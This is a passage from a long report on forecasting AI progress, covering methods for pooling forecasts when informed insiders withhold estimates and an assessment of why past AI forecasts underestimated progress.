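The correction assumes that the panel's future errors will resemble its past ones. Engelberg and colleagues object that Capistrán and Timmermann don't justify this with any assumption about why forecasters join and leave. The objection is especially serious for AI. If lab staff left the panel last year, its errors before then are a poor guide to its errors now. If the panel used to be too cautious but has since learned from its mistakes, the correction will make its forecasts too high. Estimating α and β well also requires dozens of resolved questions, and an AI panel can't use questions about 2030 until then.

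### Estimating an absent member's forecast

Johnson and colleagues keep every member in the pool, including those who miss a round. Their model predicts the outcome from all the members' forecasts, x₁ to xₙ:

outcome = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + error

The model gradually adjusts the weights θ as data on forecasters' accuracy accumulates. When a forecaster doesn't reply, the model estimates their forecast from the forecasts of those who did.

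Suppose two economists have equal weight and both usually forecast inflation of 2%. One now says 3% and the other doesn't reply. Dropping the absent economist gives a pooled forecast of 3%. If their forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 and vary equally, the best guess for the absent economist is 2% + 0.9 × 1 point = 2.9%, so the pooled forecast is 2.95%. If their forecasts are uncorrelated, the best guess is still 2%, and the pooled forecast is 2.5%. In either case the model widens the pooled forecast's range of likely outcomes because one forecast is missing.

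Johnson and colleagues tested the method on year-ahead inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found systematic differences in accuracy among that survey's participants, though these changed with how difficult the economy was to forecast. It can therefore matter who is absent. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the survey, but Johnson and colleagues used only the 16 who had replied most often. They trained the model on data up to mid-2010 and tested it on the next 57 quarters.

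The typical error was 7% to 8% smaller than the error of a simple mean of the available forecasts. Reusing each absent member's last forecast made the error 3% larger than the simple mean's, and using the member's own average made it 5% larger.

The improvement was much greater for forecasts of the whole range of possible inflation rates. The model's total logarithmic score was about 32 to 33 points higher than the simple mean's, so in a typical quarter it gave about 1.8 times as much probability to inflation rates close to the actual one. But most of the improvement came during COVID-19 and the inflation surge that followed, and the model sometimes lagged behind the simple mean before then, so we can't be sure it would help as much in calmer times.

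The results also depend on the correlation between members' forecasts, which Johnson and colleagues chose instead of estimating it from the data. Their main results use 0.99. With a correlation of zero, the typical inflation error was 13% to 16% larger than the simple mean's. For unemployment, zero worked best and reduced the error by 30% to 38%, while 0.99 gave results ranging from 5% better than the simple mean to 7% worse. Someone starting a new AI panel wouldn't know which value to choose. With 20 forecasters instead of 16, the main setting reduced the inflation error by only 2% to 4%.

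The method is designed for accuracy, but it should also reduce false trends, because the pooled forecast no longer jumps when someone misses a round. It works best when people miss rounds for ordinary reasons, such as holidays. Johnson and colleagues don't model why forecasters are absent, so the method assumes an absent member's forecast still relates to the others' as it usually does. It can't help with the 900 people in the invented panel who never replied, because there is no record of how their forecasts relate to anyone else's.

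Estimating a missing forecast from the forecaster's past agreement with the panel can also mislead when the forecaster left because of what they know. If an engineer who usually agrees with the panel stops replying after seeing an AI model pass the test, and the others still put the chance of a pass at 20%, the method will put the engineer at about 20% too.

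## Getting withheld estimates into the pool

No correction can recover evidence that nobody in the pool has seen. Organisers have to get it from the people who have it, and the best approach depends on why those people withhold their estimates. For example, an extra $500 may persuade an engineer who is busy, but not one who would lose their job by answering.

| Design | Motive it answers | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
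|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Lack of time | An ordinary forecast | The forecast or the pool | Too small for traders, and prizes can reward exaggeration |
| Anonymous or confidential submission | Reputation, fear of punishment | A forecast with no public name | The pool, or forecasts without names | The number can identify the person |
| Sealed forecast | Trading, fear of speeding up AI | A code that hides the forecast | The code now, the forecast later | People may open only their successes |
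| Secure computation | Distrust of the organisers | Random-looking pieces of a forecast | Only the pool | The pool can give away a secret |
| Employer's permission | Confidentiality rules | An ordinary forecast | The forecast or the pool | The company may allow only good news |

### Payment and prizes

Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy, using a proper score such as the Brier score, instead of paying a flat fee that is the same whether or not they think hard. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them, and concludes that comparing answers with the truth is better whenever the correct answer will eventually be known. Organisers can check only a sample of the answers. For example, a panel could announce that it will pay according to the score on one question in ten, chosen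 at random, and honest answers would still earn the most on average.

A single prize for the best forecaster is riskier because it can reward exaggeration. If 100 entrants all believe that an event has a 70% chance and all say so, they share the prize. If one of them says 100% instead, that entrant has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize. Paying each person according to their own score removes this incentive.

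Payment works less well for people who have other reasons to keep quiet. A panel that pays $2,000 a year can't match a fund's profits, and an employer may see a payment for an engineer's forecast as an attempt to buy a secret. Like bets, accuracy payments motivate people only weakly when questions take years to resolve. Lehmann adds that experts have little interest in a reward due after a global catastrophe.

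One alternative for questions about the distant future is reciprocal scoring, which pays a group according to how close its median is to another group's median. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment by Karger and others with 1,284 online participants. Those rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say gave more accurate forecasts than those with no reward for accuracy. But the method could reward insiders for withholding what they know. An engineer who has seen a model pass a test would still be paid to answer close to 16% if she expected the other group to say 16%. Lehmann makes a similar point about a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

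### Anonymous and confidential forecasts

With confidential submission, the organisers know who gave each forecast but don't publish the names. With anonymous submission, even the organisers don't know. Both protect people whose forecasts would embarrass them or annoy their employers, as long as nobody can work out who said what.

A pooled forecast that updates after every submission can reveal what an individual forecast was. If 20 people average 30% and the mean rises to 33.3% when an engineer joins, the engineer's forecast must be about 21 × 33.3 − 20 × 30 = 99%. Organisers can prevent this by adding new forecasts in large batches, but they can do little to hide who made a forecast that only a few people had reason to make.

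If forecasters are fully anonymous, organisers can't weight them by their records, can't tell whether an "OpenAI engineer" works at OpenAI, and can't stop one person from submitting ten forecasts. An intermediary could check each person's employer and issue a permanent pseudonym, but participants would have to trust the intermediary. Forecasts could also go through a channel similar to the "verifiably anonymous process" that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to create so that staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

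Some evidence suggests that anonymity encourages insiders to speak up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July by employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on July 28, when it had 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Of all the signatories, 267, or 24%, are anonymous, with only their employer shown. Murphy and colleagues' panel, by comparison, had 20 members from five leading AI developers.

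We don't know how many of the 267 would have signed if they had had to use their own names. Signing was also fairly safe, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Anonymity was more common in the 2024 letter criticising the companies, where six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, according to The Hill.

The 2026 statement is also a policy request, not a forecast. Some signatories added comments about the pace of progress. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. His comment has no date or probability, so nobody can score it or add it to a pool. An engineer willing to sign the statement might still refuse to give an estimate that depends on an unreleased model's results.

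### Sealed forecasts

Some people would be happy to share a forecast later. A trader may only need to keep it private until the trade is over, and an engineer until the model is released. They can prove what they thought at the time by using a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

1. The forecaster writes down the forecast, such as "99% that a model passes by December 31", and adds a long string of random characters.
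2. They run this text through a hash function, a standard program that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but in practice nobody can work back from the code to the text or find a different text with the same code.
3. They publish the code, and the organisers record the date.
4. Later they publish the text. Anyone can run the hash function on it and check that the code matches.

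Without the random characters, anyone could find the estimate by calculating the code for each of the 101 whole-number percentages and seeing which one matched.

Sealed forecasts don't improve the pooled forecast until people open them, which may be after the question has closed. But they let organisers measure what the pool has been missing. If lab staff's sealed forecasts turn out to have been higher and more accurate than the public pool's on 40 questions, readers have good reason to adjust the pool's next forecast upwards.

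The main risk is that people will open only the forecasts that did well. Someone could seal ten forecasts between 5% and 95% and later open whichever did best. Organisers can limit each person to one code per question and publish the number of forecasts that stay sealed. An engineer's employer may also still object when the time comes to open the forecast.

### Pooling forecasts that nobody sees

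Some people would contribute to a pool if they didn't have to trust the organisers with their forecasts. Secure computation lets several computers calculate the mean without any of them seeing an individual forecast. In the simplest version, each forecaster splits their number into random pieces and sends each piece to a computer run by a different organisation. Everyone agrees to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so someone submitting 20% might choose 512, 733 and 775, which add up to 2,020 and are therefore read as 020.

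| Forecast | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 512 | 733 | 775 |
| 40% | 108 | 641 | 291 |
| 90% | 864 | 350 | 876 |
| *Last three digits of the total* | *484* | *724* | *942* |

The three computers publish only their totals, which add up to 2,150. The last three digits give the sum of the forecasts, 150, so the mean is 150 / 3 = 50%. If two of the operators share their pieces, they learn nothing more about any one person's forecast, because the third piece could be any number, but all three together could reconstruct every forecast. Two of the three forecasters could also subtract their own numbers from the sum to find the third person's forecast, so the method needs a large group.

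Neither anonymity nor secure computation can protect a secret that the pooled forecast reveals. In the earlier example, five insiders who said 99% raised the mean of 1,000 experts from 60% to 60.2%. So small a change keeps the secret but hardly improves the forecast. If the organisers used a rule that gave the insiders enough weight to raise the pooled forecast to 95%, everyone could guess that a model had passed.

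### Permission to answer

An employer can resolve this conflict by permitting staff to estimate certain outcomes for a forecasting panel even if they have seen relevant results. *A Right to Warn* asked companies for a different promise, not to punish criticism related to risk. Companies would probably agree more readily if the questions covered the whole industry, such as the best score by any developer, and if the panel delayed publishing the estimates.

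A company that lets employees submit forecasts should give permission before it knows its next model's results. If it decides case by case, it will be tempted to approve forecasts when the model looks strong and refuse them when it looks weak, which would make the pool too optimistic. Standing permission for a fixed list of questions avoids this. Some employees may still worry about what their managers will think, so organisers could also let them submit confidentially.

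### Asking people what others will say

Organisers can also try to get more information from the informed people who do take part. One way is to ask participants for both their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, because people who know something unusual tend to realise that others don't know it.

The surprisingly popular method picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30% of people correctly say west and expect 15% of others to agree, while the other 70% say east and expect 10% to say west. The average prediction for west is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. West gets 30%, so the method picks it even though most people said east.

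The inventors tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnoses and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. These questions already had answers that some people could know. Rutchick and colleagues tested it on future events and found much smaller gains. The table shows the share of predictions that were correct, with the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's share for comparison.

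| Who predicted what | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| US elections, perfect score on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
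| Basketball, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown knowledge of the subject, and worse among students in general and self-described experts. It also needs enough informed people to noticeably affect the vote. If five of 1,000 participants know that a model will pass a test and say so, but the group expects 2% to give that answer, the right answer is less popular than expected and the method rejects it.

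Pivoting applies a similar idea to numbers. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask people for their own estimate and for the average they expect from everyone else. Suppose the public evidence about a model points to a benchmark score of 40, and half of a large panel knows nothing more. The other half have run their own tests, which average 60, the true score. They give public and private evidence equal weight, so they average 50, and the whole panel averages 45. The uninformed half expect the panel to average 40. The testers expect 42.5 on average, since they know that half the panel has no tests and they haven't seen the other testers' results. The mean guess is therefore 41.25. Palley and Soll's simplest correction is

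pivoted estimate = mean estimate + (mean estimate − mean guess)

which gives 45 + 3.75 = 48.75. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction, which gives 52.5. Multiplying it by four would give exactly 60, but the organisers would have to know how many people had run tests and how informative the tests were.

Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments, and the doubled correction beat the simple mean in all of them. It reduced the typical error by 9% for guesses of calories in food, but by only 3% and less than 1% in two sets of basketball predictions, the only future events in the data. In experiments with biased coins, it reduced the error by 27% when each informed person had seen different flips and by 8% when they had all seen the same ones. Engineers who have all seen the same test result are more like the second group. Palley and Soll's simpler correction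 also helped less when the coin nearly always landed the same way. This matters for withheld estimates because an insider's secret is most valuable when it makes the outcome nearly certain.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, turned the same comparison into a way of paying people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person gets two scores, which the organisers add together. The first is for their answer:

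ln(share of people who gave that answer / share the group predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second is for their predictions. With two possible answers it is

x₁ ln(p₁ / x₁) + x₂ ln(p₂ / x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the actual shares and p₁ and p₂ the person's predictions. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.

In the Reno example, if everyone in each group makes the same predictions, people who say west get 0.98 for their answer and −0.07 for their predictions, a total of 0.91. People who say east get −0.23 and −0.15, a total of −0.39. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the truth serum can therefore reward people for an answer they expect to be unpopular. In theory, people earn the most on average by being honest if everyone else is honest.

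In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would average 50% tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%. The researchers told another 1,822 people that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would get 50 cents. This group reported 47% tails. The researchers did not explain how the scores worked, so the warning may have mattered more than the formula. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the score for each answer made no significant difference beyond the warning. Lehmann calls the evidence for such methods "limited and generally weak", and blames this mainly on how hard they are to explain.

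The truth serum is a poor fit for small panels of insiders. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a three-person example that Witkowski and Parkes constructed in 2012, in which honesty isn't the best strategy and some participants would do better to stay out. For questions about AI that close within a year or so, organisers can avoid these problems by scoring forecasts against the outcome.

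### Structured questions

Even honest forecasts can reveal nothing about what the forecasters know. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes two experts who each privately see one of two fair coin flips and forecast an event that will happen only if the coins differ. Each expert says 50% whatever their coin shows, so no pooling rule can recover the answer from their forecasts, even though together they know it.

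Pooling works better when experts' evidence overlaps, so that each new piece adds less than the last. But Neyman and Roughgarden prove that under a weak version of this condition, no pooling rule can guarantee a better result than following a randomly chosen expert. With five experts, following one at random guarantees only 20% of the improvement over the base rate that someone with all their evidence could achieve. Under a stricter version of the condition, averaging the forecasts guarantees 34%, and extremizing the average guarantees 41% if the organisers know the base rate.

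Organisers can get around these limits by also asking each forecaster to predict the other's forecast, an approach studied in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024). In Arieli and colleagues' example, one expert knows the answer and the other knows nothing. Only the informed expert can predict the other's 50% forecast exactly, so the organisers can tell whom to believe.

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, December 2025) extended the idea to any number of experts. Suppose three experts are forecasting a benchmark score, which will differ from its expected value by the sum of four effects. All three know about one effect, worth +4 points, and each also knows about one that the others don't. These private effects are worth +1, −2 and +3, so the total is +6. The experts forecast differences of +5, +2 and +7, and the organisers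 can't tell how much of each forecast comes from shared evidence. They ask the first expert what the second will say. The first knows nothing about the second's private effect, so the answer is +4. Subtracting 4 from each forecast leaves +1, −2 and +3, and adding these to the shared 4 points, counted once, gives the correct total of +6.

When the evidence overlaps in more complicated ways, the organisers can ask each expert in turn what they would add to what the earlier experts know. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one question per expert is enough to recover all the evidence. With only d questions for n experts, the organisers can at best guarantee that no more than a share 1 − d/n of the outcome's variance is left unexplained, so five questions for 20 experts could leave 75% unexplained.

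These results assume that the outcome is a sum of independent effects and that experts know exactly how the evidence is distributed among them. Real experts would struggle to say what they could add to the knowledge of ten colleagues. The guarantee for a limited number of questions also relies on choosing experts at random, but insiders don't go missing at random. If the outcome depends entirely on a test result that only one absent engineer has seen, questioning the other 19 experts reveals nothing about the outcome.

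### Guesses about absent colleagues

Organisers could ask participants what their absent colleagues would forecast, but the answers can't contain evidence that the participants lack. In Frongillo and colleagues' model, one expert's prediction of another's forecast contains only the evidence that both have seen. The other expert's remaining evidence is as likely to raise the forecast as to lower it, so the prediction doesn't reflect it. A professor who guesses an OpenAI engineer's forecast may know that OpenAI's staff are usually optimistic, but not what happened in last week's test. A participant who works with the engineer and knows the result would already have used it in their own forecast, unless confidentiality rules prevented it. In that case, guessing what people at their company think would probably break the same rules.

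Such guesses could be more useful for measuring expert opinion. In the invented panel, if the lab staff who answered guessed their silent colleagues' average correctly, the organisers could use that guess in the sensitivity analysis and get the right average for the whole panel.

It is doubtful that people can guess their absent colleagues' forecasts well enough. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also expected others to report more, so enthusiasts may well assume that their absent colleagues are enthusiasts too. The experiments on pivoting and surprisingly popular answers also asked only about people who were taking part. Organisers of an AI panel could first ask members to predict the average forecast of the lab staff who answer, and check how close they come. Good predictions would be encouraging, but wouldn't prove that members could predict the forecasts of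 people who stay silent because of what they have seen.

### Language models as substitutes

Organisers can also fill empty places with language models, which cost little and can forecast on every question in every round. A model may improve the pool if it finds public evidence that the human participants overlooked, such as a technical detail in a long report. But it can't report an unpublished test result that appears in none of its sources, even if it is asked to answer as an OpenAI engineer.

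Adding models can make the pooled forecast worse if the pooling rule counts ten copies of one model as independent forecasters when all ten were given the same articles. A model running inside an AI company could be given internal test results, but its forecasts would then be as confidential as the staff's.

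## Whether missing insiders explain the errors in AI forecasts

Most public forecasts of AI progress in recent years have underestimated its pace. This could be because the forecasts left out insiders who had seen good unpublished results, but cautious forecasters could make the same mistake even if every insider took part. Looking at who was wrong, about what, and how far ahead they were forecasting can help distinguish these explanations.

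### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

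Three of the AI questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

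| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but still not well. On the Olympiad question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

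The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because they expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They also expected more progress on climate technology, where it made their forecasts less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

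Missing insiders can't explain much of the error on the Olympiad question. In 2022, nobody at any AI company had seen the systems that would reach gold-medal level three years later. Company staff may have had a better sense of how fast models were improving, but outsiders could also have done better with public data. Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and the pooled forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. But that comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which were about things that change slowly.

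The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier contest on AI benchmarks, from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its good result is some evidence against the idea that a pool needs insiders.

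### What the expert panel missed

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, began in 2025, and AI has already passed several of its forecasts. When the panel first met, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% expected 90% or more. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 97% for 2030.

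The panel did even worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The test had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but three between them, so existing technology could already have reached 20%.

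The panel's forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 looks reasonable now. The medians that Murphy and colleagues report for earlier dates, 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, do not. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had verified it with several proof-checkers.

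If these results count, the median forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81. The most confident tenth of the experts gave a chance of at least 44.5%, which scores 0.31 or better. Other forecasters were further off. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and reports that the median answer in AI Impacts' survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 was about 2054.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of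 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In late October, Todd thought a forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

### What lab leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies made much bolder forecasts, several of which have already failed. Murphy and colleagues list many of them. *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor) and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) assess those whose deadlines have passed.

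| Forecast | Made by | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Failed |
| AI is smarter than any single human | Elon Musk, xAI | End of 2025 | Failed |
| AI agents join the workforce | Sam Altman, OpenAI | End of 2025 | Failed |
| AI is better than almost all humans at almost everything | Dario Amodei | End of 2027 | Open |
| AGI | Sam Altman | January 2029 | Open |
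| AGI, "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

Todd thinks these leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who assumed that whatever they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. By that standard, Amodei's forecast about code was early but not foolish.

Taylor concludes that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, while Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated it. They looked at different forecasts. Taylor collected notable public statements, and points out that people who make such statements about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd mostly scored panels and surveys, which also include people who expect nothing dramatic. Todd's comparison also runs well into 2026, when progress in mathematics was especially fast.

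### Errors that insiders could have prevented

The forecast of METR's time horizon best supports the missing-insider explanation, because Anthropic already had the Mythos preview when the survey opened. If the time horizon doubled every 170 days, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected in 2025 for METR's tasks, it would grow from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 4.2 hours by the end of the year. Starting from the Mythos result on May 8 instead, it would reach 8.1 hours. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours was therefore a little low given the published record, but far too low for anyone who knew the Mythos result.

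This calculation probably exaggerates how much knowing the result would have helped. Greenblatt was discussing the time horizon for 50% success, and the Mythos preview may have been a lucky jump above the trend. Even so, a forecaster who knew the result would be very unlikely to have forecast 3.4 hours, since a model was already within 20 minutes of that with almost eight months to go.

We can use a forecast of AI companies' revenue to estimate how much of an error came from missing information. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about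 $6.4 billion, as their finance staff presumably knew.

The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to the current starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually a factor of about 4.8. The companies' own staff may also have expected faster growth, perhaps because they knew about products or contracts that outsiders didn't, but they would still have had to forecast the next year's revenue.

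Insiders also have an advantage when their company decides the outcome. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from its models from "medium" to "high" in 2025. The median forecast was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Some forecasters thought the company would be reluctant to report a higher risk, and someone involved in the decision would have known better. But Epoch AI thinks the main mistake was underestimating how much models could help people without expert knowledge, which outside researchers could have tested.

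### Outsiders who came close

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey forecast most benchmark scores well, though they were not a panel of insiders. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and they predicted a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, where the actual score was 1.13.

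The forecasters made larger errors in both directions on other benchmarks. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests whether models can use a computer, but the result was 72.6%. They predicted 62% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, but the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they predicted 88%, but the result was 80.9%.

These forecasters expected faster progress than most people. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But within the group, those who expected this by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected it later. Something they had in common, such as following AI closely enough to know the latest scores, may have mattered more.

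The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made even bolder predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had worked at OpenAI, but anything he had seen there was about a year old by then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's model had implied, although a graph they originally published mistakenly showed much faster growth. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at that point was 74.5%.

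Outsiders' forecasts of AGI also overlap with those of people who have worked at leading labs. FutureSearch lists Metaculus and many independent researchers alongside Amodei and Hassabis, although they don't all use the same definition. Taylor quotes Nikola Jurkovic, who expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of intellectual work by the end of 2029, and the blogger Zvi, whose median for AGI was 2031. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought AGI was about a decade away. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives estimates for AGI by 2030 of about 50% for Hassabis and about 28% for Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters.

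Lab leaders with similar access to inside information have made very different forecasts. Musk expected AI to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, while Hassabis thought AGI might take until 2035. Some of this difference reflects how far ahead each company was and what each person meant by AGI, but much of it probably comes from temperament and incentives rather than from what they had seen.

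### The missing difference between industry and academia

If people in industry know more than they can publish, those on the expert panel should forecast differently from professors. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on 68 forecasts. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

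This is weak evidence against the missing-insider explanation. Most of the groups had about 60 members, and comparisons between groups of that size often fail to detect differences of less than half a standard deviation. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, industry staff's forecasts could average several points higher without the test detecting it. Most industry members also don't work at the leading labs, and the best-informed people may have declined to join or skipped the relevant questions.

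Even when outsiders get inside information, they may not use it. In January 2025, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might do so within a year and a half. His statement was the most common reason LEAP's experts gave for a high forecast on the question. Those with low forecasts generally did not mention it or dismissed what companies say. One instead cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

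OpenAI released a solution to the problem Hassabis meant about 20 months after his statement. He had expected Google DeepMind to solve it, and a little sooner, but his forecast was much closer than the median expert's. The sceptics had some reason to ignore him, because other leaders' forecasts had failed. One panellist called Amodei's prediction about code "a fantastic dud". An insider's forecast therefore does little to improve a pooled forecast if participants can't tell it from advertising.

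### Shared caution

Many forecasters seem to have relied too much on the slow progress of the past. LEAP's experts with low forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution is

1 − e^(−t/25)

after t years, where e is about 2.718. From August 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. The median expert's forecasts for the first two dates were thus about what the historical rate would imply if AI helped with every new solution but did nothing to speed them up.

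The similarity shows that the median forecast reflected little of AI's recent progress in mathematics, even if the experts did not calculate their forecasts this way. It was already public that models had just reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and were improving quickly on FrontierMath.

Todd's explanation of his own errors supports the same conclusion. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster improvement that had begun in 2024 would last, so Todd often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that low benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially. A score that starts at 5% and doubles every six months reaches 40% after 18 months, but a forecaster who expects it to gain five points every six months predicts only 20%. Correcting these mistakes didn't require inside information. Todd says he had corrected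 both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Shared caution also explains why pooling forecasts did not remove the errors. A median cancels out mistakes only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median made forecasts much more accurate overall, but both superforecasters and experts still underestimated AI progress.

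### Slow updating

Forecasters may also respond too slowly to news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. A revision that large suggests that at least one of the two medians was badly wrong, but doesn't show which.

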